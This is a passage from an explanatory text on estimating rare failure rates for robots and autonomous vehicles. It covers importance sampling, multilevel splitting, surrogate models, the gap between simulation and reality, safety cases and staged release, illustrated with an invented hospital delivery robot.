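Debug testing does better in other examples, particularly when testers' instincts lead them to the most important bugs. It is also the only practical way to find a failure that ordinary testing would almost never produce. The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every repair works, so it leaves out some of the difficulties of real debugging. Most importantly, and regardless of those assumptions, Frankl and colleagues point out that debug testing cannot demonstrate that a program is extremely reliable, even if it has made it so.

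### Importance sampling

Operational testing measures reliability directly, but it takes too long when failures are rare. With importance sampling, engineers make dangerous events more common in a simulator, then give each failure less weight so that they can still estimate the ordinary failure rate.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of disturbances $x$ in real use, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the robot fails in that run and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

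$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x p(x)\,I(x).$$

Now suppose the simulator produces the same sequences with different probabilities, $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x).$$

This is the average of $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}I(x)$ over the simulator's runs. Engineers can therefore estimate the failure rate from $n$ simulated runs as

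$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,I(x_j).$$

Each run is weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability in reality divided by its probability in the simulator. A run that is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as in reality therefore counts as one-thousandth of a run. The simulator must give a nonzero probability to every failing run that could occur in reality, because weighting cannot correct for runs that the simulator never produces.

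For the original delivery robot, late messages and people stepping out each occur in 1 run in 1,000. Suppose engineers make each of them occur in half of the simulated runs, independently. Both then occur in a quarter of runs, and the robot fails in all of those. Each failure has a weight of

$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^2=0.000004.$$

The engineers would see about 250 failures in 1,000 runs, which gives an estimate of $0.25\times0.000004$, or one in a million. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is about 5.5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 330 million runs for the same precision.

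The saving depends on how well the engineers choose the new frequencies.

| Chance of a late message in the simulator | Chance of a person stepping out | Runs that fail | Runs needed for a 5.5% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 330 million |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 670,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 in 5 | 78 |

Engineers who do not know which events contribute to failure can use a program to learn how often to simulate each one. In the cross-entropy method, the program first simulates a batch of runs in which events occur at close to their real frequencies. It keeps the runs that came closest to failing, often 1% to 20% of the batch, and shifts the frequencies towards the conditions in those runs. After several rounds, failures are common enough to count. Corso and colleagues report that researchers have used this method on aircraft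 collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars.

### Why a precise estimate can miss most failures

The engineers could extend the pattern in the table by making both events occur in every run. Every run would then fail with a weight of one in a million, and a single run would give the exact answer. But they could trust that answer only if they already knew that nothing else could make the robot fail.

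Suppose the robot has another defect, which makes it fail in 1 in 10,000 runs where no message is late and nobody steps out. Its true failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. If the engineers use the 50% frequencies, only about 250 of their 1,000 simulated runs include neither event, and the new defect has a 97.5% chance of causing no failures in those runs. In that case, the engineers would report a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of about 5.5%, although the true rate is about 100 times higher.

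In the remaining 2.5% of cases, an ordinary run fails. Its weight is about 4, so it raises the estimate to about 1 in 250, roughly 40 times the true rate. Statisticians call importance sampling "unbiased" because the estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a team that runs the calculation once is still likely to get an answer far too low.

Engineers should therefore treat the one-in-a-million figure as the rate of one particular kind of failure, and test for other kinds separately. If they also make 3,000 ordinary runs without a failure, the zero-failure bound limits the total failure rate to 1 in 1,000, and the importance-sampling result cannot lower that limit.

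### When the disturbance model is wrong

The weights also depend on the engineers' figures for how often events happen in real use. The calculation for the delivery robot assumed that late messages and people stepping out are independent. Suppose instead that crowded corridors cause both. Each still occurs in 1 run in 1,000, but they coincide in 1 run in 10,000. The real failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the estimate. A fleet of 100 robots, each making 100 deliveries a day, would hit someone about once a day, while the engineers expected one collision every 100 days.

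Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. A million simulated runs would reduce the standard error to less than 0.2%, but the estimate would still be one in a million. The simulated robot behaves correctly in every run. The error is in the figure of $0.001\times0.001$ that the engineers used to calculate the weights.

Once engineers know the right figure, they can correct the estimate without rerunning the simulations. Both events occur together in a quarter of the simulated runs and in 1 in 10,000 real ones, so the correct weight is $0.0001/0.25=0.0004$. Applying it to the same 250 failures gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can also try several plausible figures the same way to see how much the estimate changes.

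To estimate how often message delays coincide with people's movements, testers need data from a working hospital. They could record both while a staff member walks beside the robot, ready to stop it. If the events coincide once in 10,000 runs, 30,000 recorded runs have a 95% chance of including at least one coincidence. If the events are independent, and so coincide only once in a million runs, the chance is 3%. However, confirming directly that they coincide no more than once in a million runs would take about 3 million recorded runs, as many as a failure-free test of the robot itself. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but not the number of real observations needed to justify the disturbance model.

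Engineers can sometimes avoid this by studying the cause. They could fill the cameras' view with people and measure whether the messages slow down. If the delays stay the same however crowded the corridor is, the engineers have a reason to assume that crowding and delays are independent without waiting for the two to coincide. But they would first have to think of crowding as a possible cause.

Smaller errors can also compound. If a failure requires ten independent events, and engineers estimate the probability of each at half its true value, their estimate for the failure will be about 1,000 times too low.

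### Multilevel splitting

Another way to estimate a rare failure is to break it into several steps, each of which is fairly common. Let $D$ be the closest the robot comes to a person during a run, and choose a series of decreasing distances $D_1,D_2,\ldots,D_K$, where the last one means a collision. With $D_0$ large enough to include every run, the failure rate is

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(D\le D_k\mid D\le D_{k-1}).$$

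Multilevel splitting estimates one factor at a time. For the delivery robot, it could work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary runs and keep the 100 in which the robot came closest to a person. Suppose that it came within 3 metres in all of them.
2. Copy these runs until there are 1,000 again, then make small random changes to each copy, such as a slightly later message. Reject any change that takes the robot back beyond 3 metres, and usually reject changes that make the run much less likely under the disturbance model.
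3. Keep the closest 100 of the new runs, which might all be within 1.5 metres, and repeat the process until the robot hits someone in the runs that remain.

If six rounds of selection each keep a tenth of the runs, the estimated probability of failure is $(1/10)^6$, or one in a million. With ten small changes to each copy, this takes about 51,000 simulations. The standard error would be about 23% at best, and larger if the copies remain similar to one another. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for a standard error of 23%.

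The method doesn't require anyone to choose new frequencies for the events, and Corso and colleagues say that it handles many variables better than the cross-entropy method does. But like a guided search, it needs a measure that changes gradually as a run gets closer to failure. If a message can only be on time or late enough to cause a failure, no series of small changes will lead from one to the other.

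The method can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the robot often passes close to people in narrow doorways without ever hitting them. Those runs could fill the first selection and exclude the runs that would have led to a collision. Because the method takes its ordinary runs from the disturbance model, it would also repeat the mistake about crowded corridors.

### Surrogate models

A detailed simulation can take minutes or hours, so even 1,000 runs may be too many. A surrogate model is a faster approximation of the simulator. Engineers fit it to a limited number of detailed simulations, then use it to predict the results of many more.

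In the earlier search example, the simulated delivery robot hit the person if the message delay was longer than the warning time minus half a second. Engineers who did not know this rule could run perhaps 100 simulations with different delays and warning times, and fit a model that predicts the boundary between safe runs and collisions. They could then apply the model to 250,000 combinations of delay and warning time, and estimate the probability of a collision by adding up the probabilities of the combinations where the model predicts one. If every combination is equally likely, the true probability of a collision is 1 in 128.

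When the region of failure is small, small errors in its boundary greatly change the estimated failure rate. If the model places the boundary a tenth of a second too far in one direction, the estimate is 44% too high, and the same error in the other direction makes it 36% too low.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a method for choosing which simulations to run. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its own uncertainty at every point. In each round, the program selects three new simulations:

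- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for failures it has not found yet
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more exactly
- one inside a predicted region of failure, with likely conditions preferred

The program runs these simulations, updates the surrogate and repeats the process. The first two choices also favour likely conditions, but less so as the search goes on.

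The researchers tested the method on three artificial problems with known failure rates. After 999 simulations, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of the true rates. Fitting the same kind of surrogate to points chosen uniformly at random gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%. The advantage was smallest on the third problem, where an ordinary grid of points gave an error of 0.3%.

A separate experiment with 90 simulations compared the full method with versions that lacked some of the three selection rules. The full method had an average error of 3.6%. A version that used only the boundary rule had an error of 94%, because it can spend its simulations refining the edge of one failure region without searching for others.

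They then applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, as part of an automatic landing system for a cargo aircraft. The program varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, or 57%. After accounting for how likely each condition was, Moss and colleagues estimated the failure rate at 0.58%. Treating the 57% as the failure rate would have overstated it by a factor of about 100.

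They had no true rate to compare with the 0.58%. They could have checked it independently, at least within the simulator, because about 17,000 ordinary simulated images would have been enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. The figure is also the chance of missing the runway in one image, not during one landing. An aircraft takes many images as it approaches, and its misses may cluster at certain distances.

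Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on their assumptions about how often each angle and distance occurs, and suggest learning those frequencies from flight data. They also recommend repeating some of the safer cases in real flights. According to the paper, the method was already supplementing the evidence used for the aircraft's Federal Aviation Administration certification.

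### Testing a self-driving car in dangerous traffic

With only two variables, a surrogate can cover the whole range of conditions. Traffic has far more variables, because every vehicle around a self-driving car keeps making new choices. These choices also make importance sampling harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its choices. If a simulator changes the probabilities of 100 choices by 10% each, the weight of a single run can change by a factor of nearly 14,000, and a few runs may dominate the estimate.

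Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by changing as few of the simulated vehicles' choices as possible (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). The vehicles normally behave like those in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises or lowers the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car being tested. The program records each change so it can calculate the run's weight afterwards.

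The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for making the final estimate more precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because nearly all the training data come from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. The researchers therefore removed those moments and joined the remaining ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". In a related experiment, where the aim was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

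The next table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
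| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The paper summarises these results as a speed-up of $10^3$ to $10^5$, excluding the runs needed to train the network. Those runs are easier to justify if a developer can reuse the trained traffic. When the team tested a second simulated car in the same traffic, without retraining the network, the method was still about 1,000 times faster.

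To check the highway result, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. The car crashed at a rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$ per run, or about 37 times in total. In learned traffic it crashed about 20,000 times as often, and after weighting, the two estimates agreed within their margins of error. This is good evidence that the calculation works, although 37 crashes can determine the true rate only to within about 27% at 90% confidence. The team also compared types of crash, but that comparison is much rougher because there were so few crashes in ordinary traffic.

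Such a check is necessary because training can produce misleading estimates, as an earlier version did when it put the crash rate too low. In that version, the network learned from the traffic it was controlling. If it stopped producing a certain kind of crash, that kind disappeared from its training data, and nothing in the training led it to produce such crashes again. The network could also improve its reward by avoiding crashes with large weights. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

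There is less evidence for the test-track speed-ups, which were larger. A real Lincoln car drove among virtual vehicles, which made crashes harmless. The team used a simplified model of traffic to keep the number of laps manageable. The comparison with 25 million ordinary laps relies on a calculation, because nobody drove those laps. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not measure how well its cameras and laser scanner would have detected those vehicles.

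All the checks in the study compare one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues argue that the results can represent the car's safety on real roads because the ordinary traffic comes from real driving data, but the main text does not compare the results with real crash rates. The study also varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, leaving out factors such as changes in weather, which the researchers say they could add with enough data.

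Measuring a low crash rate on real roads takes a great deal of driving, which makes an estimate from simulation useful but also hard to check. The 190 million ordinary tests in the highway simulation add up to 76 million kilometres. To measure the real crash rate with the same precision, a company would have to drive about that far without changing the car's software.

Engineers could first check the simulator against a more frequent failure. If it predicts that a delivery robot will get stuck once in 1,000 runs, 30,000 real deliveries should produce about 30 cases, enough to expose a large error in the prediction. If the results agreed, the engineers would have some confidence in the simulator and in their figures for common events. But they would still know little about whether a late message and a person in the corridor coincide once in a million runs or once in 10,000.

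## When results from a simulator or laboratory carry over to real use

However precise a simulated failure rate is, it describes the simulated robot. One of the premises behind any reliability claim is that the test conditions represent real use, and for a simulator or a laboratory this comes down to three questions:

1. Do the robot's physics, sensing and timing match those of the real robot at work?
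2. Do the test scenarios occur in the same proportions as in the operational profile?
3. Does the test oracle capture what matters to the people around the robot?

A mismatch of any kind can hide a real failure or create a false alarm. The table gives examples for the invented delivery robot.

| Mismatch | Failure it hides | False alarm it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, sensing and timing | Simulated messages always arrive on time, so the robot never hits anyone | The simulated floor is too slippery, so the robot slides into people it would really have missed |
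| Scenarios | Simulated visitors keep to the wall, so nobody steps out | Simulated visitors jump out 30 centimetres ahead, closer than anyone does in the hospital |
| Oracle | The collision check covers the robot's body but not the tray that sticks out in front | Every run that passes within a metre of a person fails, though nurses walk that close all day |

The "simulation gap" is the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and in the world, and the term usually refers to the first row. A laboratory removes much of that gap because it has real floors and friction, but its wireless network may be less busy than a hospital's, so messages are seldom late. Laboratory staff also know the robot and get out of its way.

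False alarms are easier to discover than false passes, because engineers investigate failures and seldom investigate passes. They can still lead to needless changes. If the test floor is more slippery than the real one, a team may slow the robot down to prevent a slide that would never happen in real use.

### Comparing runs in both worlds

Engineers use matched tests to find out how far they can trust a simulator. They test the real robot, recreate the test in the simulator with the same starting position, objects and instructions, and compare the results.

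Suppose a less reliable version of the delivery robot gets stuck in 10 of 100 real deliveries, each time because a polished floor reflects sunlight into its laser scanner. The engineers recreate all 100 deliveries in two simulators. Simulator A leaves out the reflections and makes the ramps too steep, so the robot gets stuck in 10 of the other 90 deliveries instead. Simulator B also makes the ramps too steep but reproduces the reflections.

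| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 90 |
| Simulated successes | 90 | 80 |
| Real failures that also occur in the simulator | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between real and simulated results | −0.11 | 0.67 |

Simulator A matches the real robot's average success rate exactly but doesn't help the team find the real problem. If the team fixed every failure it saw there, the simulated success rate would rise to 100%, but the real robot would still get stuck in one delivery out of ten. Simulator B underestimates the success rate by ten percentage points, but fixing its failures would also fix the real ones.

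Engineers who compare only passes and failures can also miss an error in the simulator. In the earlier search example, the simulated robot needed 0.5 metres to stop. Suppose the real one needs 0.7 metres. When messages arrive on time, it still stops at least 1.3 metres from the person, so every ordinary run passes both in the simulator and in reality. But across the full range of delays and warning times, the extra 0.2 metres nearly doubles the share of combinations that end in a collision, from 1 in 128 to 1 in 65. Engineers who compared stopping distances would see the error within a few runs.

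A real robot may succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position, so single runs on the robot and in a simulator can disagree even if the simulator is perfect. If both succeed half the time from some position, their single runs will agree only half the time. Engineers therefore need to repeat each test in both and compare the success rates.

A simulator that gets a robot's average performance wrong may still correctly rank versions of its software, or rank conditions by how much trouble they cause. A team can use the first ranking to choose a version and the second to decide what to work on first, but a hospital can't use either to work out how often the robot will fail.

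### Rebuilding a real drone flight

Engineers who design simulated scenes by hand have to guess which ones are realistic. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) presents Surrealist, a tool that starts from the log of a real flight instead. In the test case, a drone running the PX4 autopilot flew itself past a 12-metre cargo container in an empty parking area. Surrealist had to find the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle that would make a simulated drone fly the same path.

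1. It places an obstacle, simulates the flight five times and averages the paths.
2. It measures how far the average path is from the real one.
3. It changes one property, for example by moving the obstacle four metres one way and then the other, and keeps a change that brings the paths closer.
4. It doubles the size of the change after several improvements in the same direction, and halves it when neither direction helps.

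The tool compares paths with dynamic time warping, which pairs points on the two paths even if one drone flew faster, and adds up the distances between them. For one starting obstacle, the total fell from 384 to 63. Two simulations of an identical scene differ by about 59, so there was hardly any room for further improvement. The Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between the paths when they are matched as closely as possible, fell from 6.87 metres to 1.14. This took about 75 evaluations, or about three hours of simulation.

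The close match between the flight paths does not prove that the simulated world is accurate. The search was repeated ten times and ended with a somewhat different obstacle each time, yet all ten obstacles produced much the same flight. An obstacle of the wrong size could therefore compensate for an error in the simulated drone, and that compensation might fail if the obstacle were moved. A harder test would be to rebuild one flight, turn the simulated container to a new angle, and check whether the simulator predicts a second real flight with the real container at that angle.

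In its other phase, Surrealist changes a scene to make it more dangerous. MazraehKhatiri tested this on a separate scene that existed only in the simulator, in which the drone passed a building-sized obstacle at a safe distance of 3.36 metres. Surrealist added a second obstacle and moved it until the drone began to hesitate between the two. In the final scene, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. Although Surrealist had also copied a flight by the real drone, all the crashes happened in simulation. They are good candidates for a careful outdoor test, but not yet known failures of the real machine.

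### Generated tests for a walking robot

The same researcher, publishing as Khatiri, then worked with ANYbotics, a Zurich company whose four-legged ANYmal robots inspect industrial plants. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted Surrealist to generate obstacle courses for ANYmal. They began with five simple layouts, such as a narrow corridor or two boxes two metres apart. The search then moved, resized and turned the obstacles to bring the simulated robot as close to them as possible.

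They first generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation program, here called A, and ran the same tests on a newer program, B. They then generated another 422 tests against B.

| Program | Tests generated against | Success | Safety stop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

The first two rows favour B because those tests were selected in the search for being hard for A. The last row is a fairer comparison, and B still does much better. Almost all of its advantage comes from having fewer safety stops, in which a protective program halts a robot that is about to hit something. The runs in the last column, presumably mostly timeouts, were slightly more common with B.

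Whether a safety stop counts as a failure depends on the oracle, the rule used to judge a test run. Khatiri and colleagues count it as a failure because the robot does not reach its goal. A plant manager might consider a stopped robot an annoyance, but a stopped robot that blocks an emergency exit is a hazard.

ANYbotics then used the tests for six months on its own navigation software. The results are confidential, so the public evidence about real robots comes mainly from a survey of eight of the company's engineers, three of whom had used the tool. They rated the generated scenes as realistic and said the simulated failures matched those they had seen on real robots. One said Surrealist had already produced every failure they had seen.

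That cannot have been true throughout the six months, because field tests of the released software found two new types of failure. The developers asked Khatiri to generate simulated tests that targeted these failures, so that they could diagnose the problems and check their repairs.

The engineers had few worries about the simulation gap in navigation, but the ones they mentioned matter in a hospital. The simulated sensors had too little noise, the obstacles were uniform boxes and cylinders, and nothing in the scenes moved, so the tests never included a person stepping into a corridor. One engineer also wanted trials on the real robot because its onboard computer has limited capacity, whereas Khatiri had run the pilot tests on a powerful laptop. If the delivery robot's messages are late because its own computer is overloaded, a simulation on a faster computer may never show the delay.

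### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

The engineers' impressions suggest that simulation helps, but we cannot calculate a success rate from them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method that gives a valid estimate of real performance even when the simulator is biased. It measures the simulator's average error on a small set of tests run both in simulation and on a real robot, then subtracts that error from the average of a large set of simulated results.

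Let $Y_i$ be the real score in matched test $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score. With $n$ matched tests and $N$ further simulations, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the average score in the extra simulations, and the second is the correction. In one experiment, a robot arm trained only to pick up a tomato had to pick up many other objects. It scored 0.246 on average in the matched real tests and 0.188 in their simulated copies, so the correction was 0.058. The extra simulations averaged 0.174, which gives an estimate of 0.232. (A score of 1 means that the arm finished the task, and it gets part of a point for steps such as a successful grasp.)

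Extra simulations make the estimate more precise only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. The table shows three experiments, each with 60 matched tests. The last two used π0, a general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, with and without a difficult starting position.

| Experiment | Real score | Simulated score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
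|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The simulator helped most with the tomato policy, even though its average was furthest from reality there. For π0 in the easier positions, the real and simulated averages were both high, but the simulator did not predict which runs would go badly, much like Simulator A in the worked example. The near-zero correlation may be due as much to the policy as to the simulator, because there are few failures to predict when almost every real run succeeds.

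Badithela and colleagues carefully matched the simulated tests to the real ones. They used the same random seed in simulation and in reality, and averaged 20 simulated runs from starting points within a two-centimetre square around the real one. They also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible. That adjustment could remove a failure that real lighting causes, but the matched tests correct for the adjustment's effect on the average.

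The guarantee depends on the extra simulations using the same mixture of objects as the real tests. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy food and kitchenware. The extra simulated objects came from an online collection, because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists. In the four-position experiment, π0 scored 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the others. The difference could be chance, but if the collection's objects are harder, the estimate for the real ones is too low. Correcting the simulator's physics would not remove this error, because it would come from the choice of objects.

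Extra simulations also help only modestly. For the tomato policy, 700 of them reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. When up to 50,000 were added, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. Its width then depended on the uncertainty in the correction, which only more real trials could reduce.

### Testing a policy inside a generated video

Badithela and colleagues had to build digital models of their objects, scan the room and line up the cameras. A learned world model avoids much of this work. It is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show next, given what they show now and how the robot is about to move.

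In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built a simulator by further training Google's video generator, Veo 2, on recordings of robots. The policy under test receives the first images from the robot's four cameras and chooses the robot's movements. The model generates the images that would follow, the policy responds to those, and this repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. To test an unfamiliar scene, the researchers edit the first image, for example by adding a pink brush, and change the instruction to tell the robot to move the brush instead of a banana.

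Researchers compared a model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

For the best version, they also tested four kinds of change and built real copies of the edited scenes to check the results. The model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The ranking error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. To calculate it, the researchers take each condition, find the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition the model ranked on the wrong side of it, and average these differences. The mistakes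 therefore involved conditions of nearly equal difficulty.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only four conditions. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The predicted success rates were again too low, so a buyer could not have used them to estimate real performance.

The model was also useful for finding dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard. Unlike the crashes that Surrealist found, both failures also occurred on the real robot when the researchers staged the scenes with props. These were selected examples, so they do not show what proportion of the model's warnings are correct.

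Choromanski and colleagues report that the video model has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and show a case in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is holding another. An invented obstacle could cause a false alarm. If the video shows a cup staying in the gripper when it should have slipped, the test would miss a failure. Eight-second clips are also too short to show most deliveries or problems that build up over time.

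### Whether to trust a simulator about rare failures

The main arguments for simulation are cost and safety. Nobody can make three million real deliveries before opening day, or safely use real patients to test what happens when a robot fails to see them. Simulated tests are also getting faster. According to MazraehKhatiri, ANYbotics cut the time for a set of navigation tests from more than four hours to under ten minutes by moving them to a simulator that runs many copies at once. Engineers can often check a simulated failure by staging the same situation on the real robot, as the Gemini team did with the scissors.

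A simulator is likely to be least accurate in rare situations, because engineers adjust it until it matches recorded runs, and nearly all of those are ordinary. A friction model fitted to dry floors may be wrong on a wet one, and a video model that has seen few accidents has little basis for predicting one. Caltech's van Alice got stuck in the intersection despite thousands of hours of simulation.

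Small simulator errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a simulator gives the same result as reality in 99.9% of runs. If it predicts that a robot will fail 10% of the time, the true rate is between 9.9% and 10.1%. If it predicts one failure in a million runs, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000. Matched tests of ordinary runs cannot verify a predicted rate that low. If 60 matched runs all agree, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 4.9% of runs, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to one in a million would take about three million matched runs, all in agreement.

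Both arguments are sound. Together they suggest relying on simulation much more to find failures than to rule them out, and using the real trials to test the rare situations themselves. Suppose the delivery robot, with its repaired planner, always stops in time in simulation. Engineers could check the parts of that prediction separately, by measuring message delays on the robot's own computer and stopping distances on wet and dry floors. Then they could stage the rare situation 60 times on the real robot, using a delayed message and a padded dummy.

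If the robot never hits the dummy, the same 4.9% limit applies to these coincidences. If the disturbance model's rate of one coincidence in a million runs is correct, late messages would then cause a collision in at most about one run in 20 million. The result also covers only a danger that the engineers already know about. If sunlight on a polished floor can blind the laser scanner to a person, engineers using a simulator without reflections will have no reason to stage a test for it.

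## Deciding whether a robot is ready for high-stakes use

By now the hospital could have records of several thousand deliveries without incident, a set of fault-injection results, a simulated failure rate and 60 staged encounters with a padded dummy. None of these alone justifies using the delivery robot around patients, because the ordinary runs are too few to rule out rare failures and the other tests cover only dangers that somebody thought of. Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

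### A safety case for the delivery robot

The argument starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong. For the robot with the repaired planner, the claim could be: "In this hospital's ward corridors, this software version hits a person no more than once in 10 million deliveries." At ten deliveries an hour, that is one collision in a million hours, which is Musa's limit for an accident that kills one or two people. Testing the claim directly would take 30 million deliveries without a collision.

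The claim includes the operating conditions, which here are ward corridors and lifts, wet or dry floors, visiting hours, a top speed of 1 metre a second, and loads of meals and non-urgent medicines. It does not cover the emergency department or urgent drugs.

The team then lists the hazards and its evidence on each. The evidence below is as invented as the robot.

| Hazard | Protection | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
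|---|---|---|---|
| A message is late as someone steps out | The planner slows as its data age | No collision in 3,000 runs with injected delays, or in 60 staged encounters | How often delays and people coincide |
| The camera software misses a person | A separate laser scanner triggers a stop | Staged tests with wheelchairs, pale blankets and dim light | Sunlight on a polished floor may blind the scanner |
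| The robot cannot stop in time | Speed limit | Stopping distances on wet and dry floors | Worn brakes, fresh floor polish |
| The robot stops in a dangerous place | Staff can push it aside | Timed drills at fire doors | Nights with few staff |
| A patient gets the wrong medicine | Drawers open only for the right ward's badge | 3,000 checked deliveries | Staff may load the wrong drawer |

The last two rows need claims of their own, since a robot can block a fire door without touching anyone.

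The first row shows how the argument works. If late messages and people coincide once in a million runs, the 60 clean encounters support a limit of about one such collision in 20 million deliveries. That is half the permitted total, which leaves the other half for all other causes. But if crowding makes them coincide once in 10,000 runs, the limit rises to one in 200,000, about 50 times the permitted total.

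The team could spend months recording coincidences to find out which figure is right, or it could run more staged encounters so that the answer matters less. With 6,000 staged encounters and no collision, the limit would be one in 20 million even if the events coincide once in 10,000 runs. A rig that pushes out the dummy once a minute would need 100 hours to do this. Writing the argument down is useful partly because the team can then see where another 100 hours of testing would help most.

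No row covers a hazard that nobody has listed. The team's only evidence about such hazards comes from its ordinary deliveries, and 3,000 deliveries without a collision limit the total collision rate only to one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. The case therefore rests on a judgement that the list is nearly complete. If that judgement is wrong, the hospital can still reduce the harm by padding the robot and lowering its top speed, since both help whatever the cause of a collision.

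A safety case can also mislead the people who write it, because they usually want approval and tend to look for evidence that supports the claim. A separate team should be paid to look for flaws in the argument, and the team's unanswered objections should stay in the document. The arithmetic should be checked too, because the chance of error grows with the number of limits. If the method for setting each limit gives a wrong answer up to 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of five limits is wrong could be as high as 25%.

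Finally, the hospital decides in advance what would withdraw its approval:

- If a robot touches a person in a way the case did not predict, every robot stops until engineers know why.
- If the logs show even one late message coinciding with a person stepping out in the first 30,000 deliveries, the team has to redo the first row, because that would be unlikely if the true rate were one in a million.
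- If the software, the wireless network or the building changes, approval lapses for whatever the change affects until the team has repeated the relevant tests.

Someone other than the manufacturer should have the power to apply these rules. Otherwise the manufacturer can argue about each one after the event.

### Staged release

In their 2016 paper on testing autonomous vehicles, Koopman and Wagner recommend releasing a vehicle first under narrow conditions and relaxing those conditions in steps. A vehicle that drives only on certain roads, at low speed and in good weather meets fewer kinds of situations, so its developers have less to test and can make a shorter argument that it is safe. They also need to show that the vehicle detects when it has left those conditions and responds safely, since a snowstorm can start during a drive that began in good weather.

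For the delivery robot, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Where and when | Supervision | Clean runs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One corridor, at night | A staff member walks beside it | 300 |
| 2 | One ward, by day | A staff member walks beside it | 3,000 |
| 3 | One ward, by day | Staff nearby, remote stop | 30,000 |
| 4 | The whole hospital | Remote stop | |

If the robot has a defect that makes it fail once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 96% chance that the defect will appear in the first two stages, while someone is walking beside the robot with a stop button. If the hospital had begun with stage 4, the first sign of the defect could have been an injured patient. However, a robot with the original one-in-a-million defect has a 97% chance of completing all 33,300 runs without failing and entering general use.

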